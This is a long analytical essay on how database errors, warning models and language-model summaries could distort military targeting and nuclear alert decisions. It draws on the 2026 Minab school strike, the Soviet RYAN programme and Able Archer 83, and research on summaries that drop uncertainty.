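After five rounds the odds are 8 to 1 and the probability is 89%, although the evidence still justifies only 33%. The error grows with every run, whereas counting a report twice in sensor fusion distorts one result. Because the five entries have different dates, they look like steady confirmation. Software could leave out the model's earlier entries only if it had the record of origin, which the copying program dropped.

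Training can also hide the error. Suppose an early version of the model labelled 50 civilian buildings beside military bases as military. Engineers train the next version on 40 of these entries and test it on the other 10. The new version repeats the mistake, and because the stored labels contain the same mistake, the test counts all 10 answers as correct. To discover the problem, the engineers would need test cases that no earlier model had labelled.

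No public report documents either kind of feedback in a targeting or nuclear database. The Defense Innovation Unit wants to reuse its system's analysis for training, which shows how such feedback could arise. People can produce a similar effect without a model. If several reviewers leave an entry unchanged, a reader may assume that they confirmed it. This may have happened with the record of a site in Iran.

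### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites two other counts, Amnesty International's of 156 dead, including 120 children, and Iranian state media's of at least 168 children and 14 teachers.

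The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, a fence went up between them, the watchtowers disappeared, and the building gained three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The school also had its own website. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency still coded the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used that outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike, according to the preliminary findings in the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026).

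One analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and entered remarks about them in a digital intelligence tool. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that this tool had no link to the official database the United States uses to develop strike targets. The remarks never reached commanders. Reviewers looked at the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

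That database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The Defense Intelligence Agency plans to replace it with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which is more automated and uses AI, but the transition is years behind schedule. The Decoder also reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, and that GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Straight Arrow News cites a CNN report that the old intelligence on Iran came from both MIDB and MARS, so a newer system does not by itself update old entries.

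NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, because images that old would date from about 2019, and the fence and sports field had been visible for years by then. Perhaps the images lacked the necessary detail, or the people who looked at them saw a base because they expected one.

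Before the war, the site was entered into the Maven Smart System with its classification uncorrected. Maven, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff choose and rank targets. The site was among the targets recommended for the first day, when US forces hit more than 1,000. According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some Centcom personnel expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Centcom's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one and did not review the site. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's findings, says confidence in the military classification remained high through the human reviews that followed.

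CNN's sources described a more deliberate failure. According to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had built-in alerts for records that needed a fresh check, and commanders set them aside to move quickly. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first and left many fixed sites for later. "It was obviously old info," one source said. Both accounts could be true if some commanders knew that the records were old while other staff trusted Maven to catch errors. The remedies would differ, because engineers can fix a missing date or note, but that does not help if a commander overrides the alert.

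### Competing explanations

The Pentagon's investigation sent its findings to Centcom in April, according to Egypt Independent. In October, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that senior officials intended to withhold the full report until after the elections at the earliest. It appears to have remained unpublished as of early December. Almost all public information about the review comes from anonymous officials. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, and UN investigators found reasonable grounds to consider it a war crime.

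Former military officials blamed people, not AI, for the strike on a school in Iran. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported in March that the compound had probably been on a target list that Centcom compiled over decades. Analysts either missed the school or failed to add it to the database. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. He also says that the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas this site was fixed and already listed. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, which is part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The two accounts are compatible if Claude was choosing from an existing list.

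Officials involved in the Pentagon review later told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI was one of several causes, along with outdated intelligence, rushed planning and staff cuts. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for the data, and that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract specifies. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these functions have already caught some anomalies.

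These explanations concern different parts of the failure. The reports largely agree that the wrong classification stayed in the database because of human error, and none of them attributes the original classification to an AI system. Over-reliance on Maven would explain why staff did not catch the error in February, but the evidence for it is weaker because it depends on officials' descriptions of an unreleased report. Palantir's denial concerns its contractual duties and how its software works, so staff could still have relied on Maven for a check it was never meant to perform.

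It is also unknown whether Maven influenced the strike in the strict sense. Investigators would have to know how it ranked the site and whether Centcom would have attacked the same building on the first day if the ranking had been different. Speed matters even if the software added no errors. If 1% of the entries in a target list are wrong, a staff that approves 100 targets a day will approve about one mistaken target, and a staff that approves 1,000 will approve about ten. Lawfare argues more generally that AI lets bad data produce bad results at unprecedented speed and scale.

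The wrong entry in the Minab case came from people, so it is not a documented case of an AI output becoming a stored fact. It does document the later stages, in which contrary evidence stayed in a separate system and both staff and software used an old entry as if it were current.

### Records that conventional and nuclear staffs may share

Nuclear planners and intelligence officers need many of the same facts as their conventional colleagues, such as which unit occupies a garrison and what a building contains. The public evidence that they use the same records is indirect. Reports on Minab describe MIDB as the official database for developing American strike targets, and the Defense Intelligence Agency, not Centcom, oversees it. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, by the blogger dolos, describes it as a database of targets worldwide. Nuclear and conventional systems are also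 entangled, which makes sharing likely, although GAO's finding concerns whole systems and not individual entries.

None of this evidence shows a nuclear planner and a Centcom officer using the same site record. Maintaining two separate descriptions of every foreign base would be wasteful, but nuclear staffs may keep their own copies or recheck important entries. The reports on Minab also do not mention Maven being used in nuclear planning.

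If the staffs do share records, an unlinked note could matter in the invented crisis over nine missile launchers. Suppose the main database lists their garrison as a nuclear brigade, while a note in another system records that the unit changed to conventional missiles four years ago. When the launchers leave, the imagery model, the analyst and the planning software all treat the move as a nuclear dispersal because they all used the same entry, so their agreement is another common-cause failure. If the database instead lists a site as conventional when it now holds nuclear missiles, a conventional staff might attack it, and the adversary could take this for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

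The Minab mistake would matter less to a nuclear planner's choice of target, because the school stood fewer than 100 yards from the naval installation and a nuclear weapon aimed at the base would have destroyed both. For a nuclear decision, the more serious errors concern which forces are at a site, whether they have nuclear weapons and how ready they are. Nuclear planners also have more time in peacetime than Centcom had in the last days before the war, but the Minab entry had already been wrong for about a decade by then, so time alone does not ensure that errors are corrected.

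AI could help find such entries. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want automated checks against public services such as Google Maps, which might well have caught a school with its own website. A closed missile base may have no public listing, so the lack of a contradiction would be weak evidence that its entry is correct. For those sites, comparing old and new satellite images would be more useful. Any warning would still have to reach the main database with its date and source, because one that stayed in the comparison tool would be no more use to a planner than the analyst's 2019 remarks.

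## Machine-made intelligence assessments and alert decisions

A database can record how many missile launchers a garrison holds, but intelligence officers must infer the owner's intentions from *indicators*, which are observable events that become more likely when a state prepares for war. Most indicators are weak because events such as troops returning early from leave, a minister canceling a trip or a hospital appealing for blood usually have ordinary explanations. A computer model can combine hundreds of these signs into one estimate of the danger. That estimate may lead a government to raise its alert level, disperse its forces or revise its plans for striking first, long before anyone considers a launch order.

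### From weak signs to one estimate

A simple indicator model weights each sign by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the sign appears before an attack than at other times. The model multiplies the starting odds of an attack by the ratios for all the signs that officers have observed, as fusion software does with sensor readings. Suppose the starting probability of an attack is 1 in 10,000, and officers observe ten signs, each twice as likely before an attack as at other times. Together the signs multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises the probability to about 9%.

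The result is correct only if the signs are independent. A large military exercise could produce all ten, because it cancels leave, increases radio traffic and moves aircraft and commanders. All ten reports would be true, and none would be copied from another, but they would show little except that an exercise was under way. If such exercises are twice as common before an attack as at other times, the correct probability is only about 0.02%.

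A machine-learning model could learn that these signs occur together if its training data included enough exercises. It would have no real examples of the signs preceding a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed rival, because no state has launched one. Developers would have to substitute conventional wars, simulations or expert opinion, so each of the model's weights would be partly a guess.

### How often an alarm is right

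Even a very accurate model gives mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. In another invented example, a rival is preparing an attack in 1 of every 10,000 periods. The model detects 99% of preparations and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other periods. Over a million periods, the results would be:

| | Attack in preparation | No attack in preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 |

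The probability that an alarm is right is therefore

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%. If each period lasts a fortnight, the model gives a false alarm roughly every four years, while a real preparation occurs about once in 385 years.

Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely help, because an alarm would still be right only about 1% of the time. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise that figure to about half. If officials believe that a crisis has raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 100, they can expect even the original model's alarm to be right half the time. Two officials who trust the model equally can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same alarm if they start with different estimates of that chance.

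A 1% chance of attack may still justify a precaution. Let *C* be the cost of the precaution if no attack is coming, and *B* its net benefit if one is. The precaution is worth taking if

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*),

where *p* is the probability of an attack. If dispersing bombers brings 200 times as much benefit in a real attack as it costs in a false alarm, the threshold is about 0.5%, and a 1% alarm exceeds it. For a pre-emptive nuclear strike, *C* is the cost of starting a nuclear war by mistake, so the threshold would have to be far higher. A doubtful assessment is therefore much more likely to change an alert level than to cause a launch directly. But *C* also includes the rival's reaction to the precaution, which is difficult to estimate and easy to leave out.

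### RYAN and the measure of Soviet strength

RYAN, a Soviet programme to detect preparations for a surprise American attack, took its name from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Most public information about its supposed computer model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The US government declassified much of the review in 2015.

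According to the Board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. Its database held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, labour, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, reportedly received results monthly.

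The model set the combined power of the United States at 100 and measured Soviet power against it. The KGB's experts considered a score of 60 safe and 70 desirable. A score below 40 would have meant dangerous inferiority, and the KGB and military leaders would have told the Politburo that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

No public source gives the formula. The simplest one that fits the description is

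score = 100 × Σ*wᵢsᵢ* / Σ*wᵢuᵢ*,

where *sᵢ* and *uᵢ* are the Soviet and American values for factor *i*, and *wᵢ* is its weight. Suppose there were only two factors, with the United States at 100 on both and the Soviet Union at 90 in military strength and 30 in economic strength. With equal weights, the Soviet score would be 60, which the KGB considered safe. If the economy counted for three-quarters of the total, the same facts would give 45. Someone had to choose the weights, and a Politburo member who saw only the score could not tell how much depended on that choice.

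The score also contained no direct evidence of American intentions. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority, so a weaker Soviet economy could make an attack seem more likely even if nothing had changed in Washington. Soviet vulnerability was poor evidence that an attack was coming, but the model's estimate of Soviet weakness may have been accurate. The Board cites American simulations suggesting that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required.

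The Board could not establish how much the model affected Politburo thinking. A partly censored passage mentions a pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but the Board found no evidence of contingency plans based on it. It suspected that the numbers appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

### How collection orders shaped the evidence

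In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made warning of a nuclear attack its top priority for intelligence collection. He gave staff until November to prepare instructions for officers abroad, some of whom thought the instructions were poor because they had been rushed. *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* (Colom Piella, 2024) describes the categories of indicators that the resulting program, RYAN, eventually used. The ordinary causes in the table are illustrations.

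| Category | What officers were to watch | A possible ordinary cause |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Leaders' locations, schedules and meetings | An election or illness |
| Military | Alert levels, exercises, troop movements, volume of communications | Annual training |
| Intelligence | Staff at embassies and activity near Eastern borders | A change of personnel |
| Civil defence | Blood donation, vaccination, shelters, food stocks | A local health campaign |
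| Economic | Transfers to banks in neutral countries, slaughter of livestock | Taxes or meat prices |

From February 1983, officers in NATO capitals had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new. The rule was sound in principle, because a model needs data on how often officers checked a sign and found it normal. But according to the Board, the London office often missed these reports and sent any alarming information it could find. Officers there did not believe that an American attack was imminent, but they tried to satisfy Moscow. One forwarded an item about a local blood donation campaign, and headquarters praised it as especially interesting. Another report, on a cruise missile exercise, came from a British newspaper but reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". KGB field reports customarily did not name their specific sources.

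Leaving normal findings out of reports can make increased monitoring look like increased danger. Suppose officers watch 200 signs, and each looks abnormal in 5% of peaceful fortnights. They will find about 10 abnormal signs in a peaceful fortnight. If headquarters becomes worried and has them watch 400, they will find about 20. The rate is still 5%, but a model that receives only the abnormal signs will show the danger doubling.

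The Board described a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which worried leaders demanded more reports, and the reports worried them further. According to Unredacted (2014), the KGB received funding for 300 new posts to watch for a Western first strike, and East German documents hint at concern about a lack of "clear-headedness" over RYAN. American agencies may also have added to the alarm by accident. The FBI told the Board that some material passed to Soviet intelligence through double agents could be read as implying that the United States planned to attack first.

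### What happened during Able Archer

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. It simulated a move from normal readiness to a general alert. The wider series of manoeuvres included an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers on 170 flights under radio silence, according to the National Security Archive. In some messages, participants accidentally called bomber flights nuclear "strikes".

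The Board had little doubt that the exercise genuinely worried Soviet leaders, though it could not tell how much. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The Soviet military suspended all flights except intelligence missions, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. But American intelligence detected none of the large-scale mobilisation it expected before a Soviet attack on NATO. The alert appears to have ended on 11 November.

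Colom Piella argues that the traditional account, in which RYAN turned Soviet suspicion into panic, is probably wrong because RYAN was still a project in 1983. That account relies heavily on Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain. In Colom Piella's reconstruction, RYAN began in 1979 as research into using computers to analyse intelligence, became partly operational in 1984 and may never have worked fully. In 1986, several analysts still thought its computer system could not support decisions.

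East German records substantially support this argument. In the Stasi's *About the Talks with Comrade V A Kryuchkov* (1983), dated the first day of the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German colleagues that Moscow had not yet made any central decisions on RYAN. A memorandum that Colom Piella dates to August 1984, summarised by the Digital Archive, describes a new early-detection system using "objective" indicators that would be hard to manipulate. The KGB's catalogue of indicators, also in the Digital Archive, dates from November 1984. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* similarly describes the 1981–1989 project as an effort to *develop* a warning system.

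Colom Piella also thinks the model of relative strength was probably a separate system at the Soviet defence ministry. Gordievsky may have confused it with RYAN's computer, and Washington may have repeated the mistake. This would explain why the model described in the American review compared national power while RYAN's indicators tracked signs of attack. The argument is plausible but rests partly on an interview with an anonymous official, and the East German files do not settle it.

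His stronger conclusion, that there was no nuclear crisis at all, goes beyond this evidence. Soviet leaders could have read worrying reports without a working computer, and he accepts that Moscow was sending officers instructions about RYAN from February 1983. He doubts the telegram of 8 or 9 November that reportedly asked KGB offices about alerts at American bases, because no one has been able to verify it. He also acknowledges that the unusual Soviet military movements have no satisfactory explanation. Other historians, including Simon Miles and Mark Kramer, also reject the idea of a serious war scare during the exercise, though most Soviet archives remain closed.

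In 1984, President Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were making propaganda. The National Security Archive concludes that the answer was "both". This fits much of Colom Piella's evidence, since fear could have shaped Soviet decisions even if the computer did not. None of these sources shows that a computer score caused the November 1983 alert. The known score of 45 dates from 1984 and was above the critical threshold.

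### When one side's alert becomes the other's indicator

The war scare shows how far precautions can go without a decision to launch. According to the Board, missile submarines on duty had up to four hours to prepare a launch before 1980, but by some time between 1982 and 1985 they could do it within 20 minutes. In August 1981, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had his allies sign a plan that let Moscow order their forces to war without consulting them. One of its scenarios was a Soviet strike to pre-empt an American surprise attack. In January 1983, the Soviet military added a special alert condition for a surprise attack in progress, under which units would disperse and prepare to launch.

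Soviet leaders who expected an American attack could have taken these measures defensively, while an American analyst could reasonably have seen them as preparations for a Soviet attack. If a state that fears an attack is as likely to disperse its bombers as a state planning one, dispersal has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and does little to distinguish the two. A model that compares attackers only with states at peace would give dispersal far too much weight as evidence of a planned attack.

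The resulting loop can be written as a simplified model. Let *x* and *y* be the alert levels of two rivals, each with a baseline of 1, and let *k* be how strongly each reacts to the other:

*x* = 1 + *ky* and *y* = 1 + *kx*.

If *k* is below 1, both levels settle at 1 / (1 − *k*). They settle at 2 when *k* = 0.5 and at 10 when *k* = 0.9, although neither side has become more hostile. If *k* is 1 or more, the levels keep rising unless a limit outside the model stops them. An AI system that finds more indicators could increase *k*, while one that correctly identifies exercises could reduce it. Faster analysis would also shorten each round of reactions. RYAN's officers were supposed to report every two weeks, whereas two automated systems might respond to each other within hours. Automated systems could also detect sooner that the other side had stood down.

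In November 1983, the officers in charge of Able Archer saw signs that Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert and did not respond, which broke the loop of each side reacting to the other's alerts. The Board thought they had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance". Soviet commanders had also ordered many of their measures kept secret. The secrecy may have prevented a stronger American reaction, but it would also have suited preparations for a surprise attack.

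In the Board's view, American analysts later made the opposite mistake to the one the KGB risked. In two 1984 national intelligence estimates, they stated confidently that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board wanted analysts to give each major explanation a probability and estimate the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Soviet fear is real, and that ignoring real fear would cause 1,000 units of harm, while taking false fear seriously would cause 10. The expected harm is 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 from ignoring the fear and 0.8 × 10 = 8 from taking it seriously. An AI system that reports only the most probable explanation would omit the 20% chance that justifies caution.

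### Warning before launch

Military planners use the phrase "left of launch" for action against a missile before it leaves the ground, including cyberattacks, sabotage and strikes on launchers. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the phrase's first public use to a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy. It argues that AI-aided prediction will make early strikes more tempting, because leaders who believe a launch is coming can present them as defence. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists, whom the magazine quotes, criticised an earlier Trump administration review of missile defence for including attacks on missiles before launch, which she considered a first-strike capability.

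The rival's reaction makes the danger greater. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) write in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that a state that fears falling behind in AI may diversify its nuclear forces or plan to launch on warning, before enemy warheads arrive. Either change would give the other side's warning model more to detect. In an article quoted by The New Republic, Shanahan calls the widespread use of AI to find and continuously monitor other states' nuclear forces "especially destabilizing".

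Predictive tools already exist outside nuclear command. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, cite reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with US special forces have tested AI for anticipating attacks. Erskine and Miller expect such systems to contribute more directly to decisions about going to war. They also worry that leaders will mistake statistical predictions for reasoned judgements, which would make the predictions easier to defer to.

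According to The New Republic, Rhombus made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which about 25,000 (78%) were accurate. That success rate is weak evidence of how well the tool would warn of a nuclear attack. In the base-rate example, a program that always predicted "no attack" would be right 99.99% of the time but would never detect an attack. A useful evaluation would show how often the tool missed rare events and how often it predicted ones that didn't happen. If a government struck after every alarm in the base-rate example, about 99 of every 100 strikes would hit a rival that was not preparing an attack.

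The opposing argument is that better intelligence can reassure leaders. Rhombus officials say their system helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases, which could have looked like nuclear escalation, was something else. The New Republic gives no independent confirmation of this claim.

In the base-rate example, when the model gives no alarm, the probability of an attack falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 990,000. This assumes that the model detects 99% of attack preparations, a rate no one could measure for real nuclear attacks. If it detected only half, the absence of an alarm would lower the probability only to about 1 in 20,000.

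RYAN also offers some historical support. The Board presumed that the huge collection effort never found concrete signs of an American attack, and thought this might have helped persuade the Politburo to reconsider its fears in 1984. By early 1985, the KGB no longer took the threat seriously. But that took years of searching, and a government in a fast crisis might have only hours.

Whether warning encourages a strike also depends on what a leader could lose by waiting. Images that show a rival's launchers at rest can calm a government, but they also reveal where to aim. A government that expects to lose most of its weapons in a surprise attack has a reason to act on a doubtful alarm, while one whose forces would survive can wait for better evidence.

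## Language-model summaries and briefing drafts

A senior official usually receives the results of warning models and databases in a daily summary, a briefing paper or a few spoken sentences. Staff can now use a *language model*, a text-generating program trained on a vast amount of writing, to select reports, shorten them and draft the briefing. The model can change what a reader concludes without adding a false statement.

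### One report, before and after

In the invented crisis over nine missile launchers, suppose that an analyst writes this assessment on 5 May:

> Nine mobile launchers left their garrison between 1 and 3 May. They are probably taking part in the spring exercise, which began in early May in four of the past five years. Fuel trucks went with them, as they did last year. The launchers are unlikely to be dispersing before a launch. We have low confidence in these judgments because cloud has covered the garrison since 3 May and we cannot see whether its support vehicles have left.

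The next morning, a commander's briefing paper contains this paragraph:

> Analysts cannot rule out that nine mobile launchers, which left their garrison with fuel trucks, are dispersing before a launch. The last launchers left on the day the country's president cancelled a trip abroad. Nobody has seen the garrison's support vehicles since 3 May. An exercise is also possible.

The staff could defend every sentence, but the analyst's main conclusion has become an afterthought. The text changed in five steps.

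1. **Selection.** Forty reports arrived overnight, and a model chose eight. It chose the launcher report and left out one about other units joining the spring exercise.
2. **Summary.** The model removed the dates of earlier exercises, last year's fuel trucks, the cloud and the low confidence. It also changed "unlikely" to "cannot rule out".
3. **Merger.** The model combined the report with another about the president's trip, which gave illness as the reason for the cancellation. Without that reason, the two events seem connected.
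4. **Redrafting.** An officer asked for a punchier version, and the model moved the possible launch to the top.
5. **Oral briefing.** With thirty seconds to speak, the briefer tells the commander that nine launchers are out with fuel, the president has cancelled a trip and analysts can't rule out a launch. The exercise has disappeared.

Human staffs made all of these changes long before language models existed. A model can make them across far more reports, often in the same direction.

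### Words of probability and confidence

Intelligence Community Directive 203, a standard for US intelligence agencies, is meant to prevent some of these changes. It grew partly out of the failed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which the National Intelligence University lists among estimates with unexplained statements of confidence. In 2004 Congress required the agencies to check whether their products expressed uncertainty properly, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007. The latest revision dates from June 2023, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's website.

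The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the intelligence agencies. Its directive *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts who express a likelihood to use one of two sets of terms, which are tied to numerical probabilities.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
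| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment, not the likelihood of the event. An analyst can have high confidence that a tossed coin has an even chance of landing heads, and low confidence that a launch has an even chance of happening. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

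Summarising can break these rules in several ways. A model might replace the analyst's "unlikely", which meant 20–45%, with "cannot rule out", which is not in the table and would be true at 2% or at 70%. It might also shorten the judgement to "analysts judge with low confidence that a launch is unlikely". This puts likelihood and confidence in one sentence, and a hurried reader could take it to mean that a launch is fairly likely.

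Merging can change a probability even if the model keeps the analysts' own word. Suppose one report states that the exercise will probably end by Friday, and another that the launchers will probably go home if it does. If each probability is 70%, the chance that both things happen is

0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49,

or a "roughly even chance". A model might combine the reports as "the exercise will probably end by Friday and the launchers will go home". A reader could easily apply "probably" to both events, which would overstate the chance by a full band.

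ODNI also requires analysts to separate information from judgment, discuss plausible alternatives and put a clear main message first. The customer should receive the message the analyst intended. The briefing paragraph puts a clear message first, but it isn't the one the analyst intended. However, the directive applies to intelligence agencies' analytic products, so it may not cover a summary that a commander's own staff prepares from them.

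### What the reader sees, and in what order

Selection can mislead even if every summary is accurate. Suppose 10 of 40 overnight reports are alarming and 30 are reassuring. If the model selects 6 alarming reports and 2 reassuring ones for the briefing, the alarming share rises from 25% to 75%. A model biased toward routine news could instead leave out a real warning.

A summary can also favour some parts of a report over others. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. They split each text into thirds and measured how closely the summary matched each part. In 5.94% of cases, it matched the beginning markedly better than the middle. Some of this may be good editing, since writers often put important points first. But if a report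 opens with a troop movement and later gives reasons to doubt it, a summary that favours the beginning could underplay those reasons.

The order in which people read a summary and its sources also matters. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 Americans to judge four products that a friend wanted. Participants read a product description, then an AI summary and customer reviews in random order, and gave their opinion after each. The researchers used real Amazon summaries and rewrote them to make positive and negative versions. The summaries had more influence when participants read them first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes moved their opinions more.

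Choosing a dog leash is very different from judging a missile warning, but the result is relevant to the order in which staff present documents. An officer who reads the model's summary first may interpret the full assessment in light of it. The reviews could displace a first impression, which suggests that reading the original assessment might do the same.

### How qualifiers disappear

The best measurements of how language models change words that express certainty come from medicine, where "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" can lead to different treatments. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 1,200 hospital documents containing 9,184 findings whose wording showed how certain the doctor was. Three models then summarised each document for another clinician and rewrote it for patients.

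The summaries kept 50–55% of the findings. The models preserved the original level of certainty in only 43–46% of those findings and turned about two in five into definite statements. They rarely added doubt. Prompting them to keep uncertain statements uncertain raised the share of findings that kept their original certainty to 56–63%.

When Du and colleagues instead asked one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the certainty of single findings, it was right 78% of the time. It could often recognise qualifiers that it left out when summarising. Checking the draft against the source in a second pass might therefore catch many errors, though the researchers did not test this.

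These numbers have some weaknesses. The researchers used software to find the qualifiers, and two reviewers judged 82% of a sample of the extractions correct. About a third of the findings were plain negatives, such as "no fracture". All three models date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

A shift towards certainty could make a crisis look either more or less serious. If "probably an exercise" became "an exercise", the summary would falsely reassure the commander. Alessa and colleagues also found changes in both directions. A separate model judged that the summaries changed the tone of the source in 21.86% of cases. In the news interviews, the most common changes were from neutral to negative and from negative to neutral. The study did not test whether the changes affected readers.

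Models can also make a limited finding sound general. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries from 10 models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes:

- a claim about a measured group became a claim about everyone
- a past result became a present fact
- a description became advice

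Advice to act would be an especially serious problem in an intelligence briefing, because analysts are supposed to leave decisions about action to others.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one such broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When Peters and Chin-Yee told the model to avoid inaccuracies, 80 of its summaries did. They also compared models' summaries of full medical articles with summaries by human experts, and the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries contained one, about 68% of the models' would.

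The models varied widely. Summaries by three versions of Claude did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, while the newer of the two LLaMA models did much worse than the older one. Using a setting that makes the output less random cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. A staff choosing a model for this work would need to test it on the kind of reports the staff handles, because neither a newer version nor a request for accuracy guarantees a faithful summary.

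### Redrafting and the person who signs

An officer who asks a model to improve a draft still approves the result. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such approval keeps the text from misrepresenting the writer. In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals. A model then produced another version from the writer's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating, and the writer could edit it freely. A separate group of 10,017 readers judged both versions without knowing which was which.

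Writers edited the model's version only 23% of the time, mostly in small ways, and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. Readers saw the writers as more confident, by 7.8 points on a 100-point scale, and more extreme, by 4.5 points. The differences shrank but persisted when the model received a full paragraph to rewrite. In a second experiment, warnings about such distortions did not reliably change how often writers edited the text.

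The increase in perceived confidence was 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs had made them seem least confident, but only 2.6 points for those who already seemed confident. A commander could therefore lose a useful clue, since analysts may write more hesitantly when their evidence is thin. If a model makes all their writing sound equally assured, the commander has to rely entirely on the formal statement of confidence, which a summary may already have dropped. The new wording also makes it harder to match the text to its original.

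Models do not always make a draft more extreme. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who relied heavily on a model than among those who wrote alone. The tasks and prompts differed, so the two findings need not conflict. Weakening a firm warning would misrepresent its author as much as making a tentative warning sound firmer.

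Writing with a language model can also change the writer's own views. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in March 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about public issues while a model suggested sentence completions that the researchers had deliberately biased. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The views participants expressed afterwards moved towards the model's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias or its influence.

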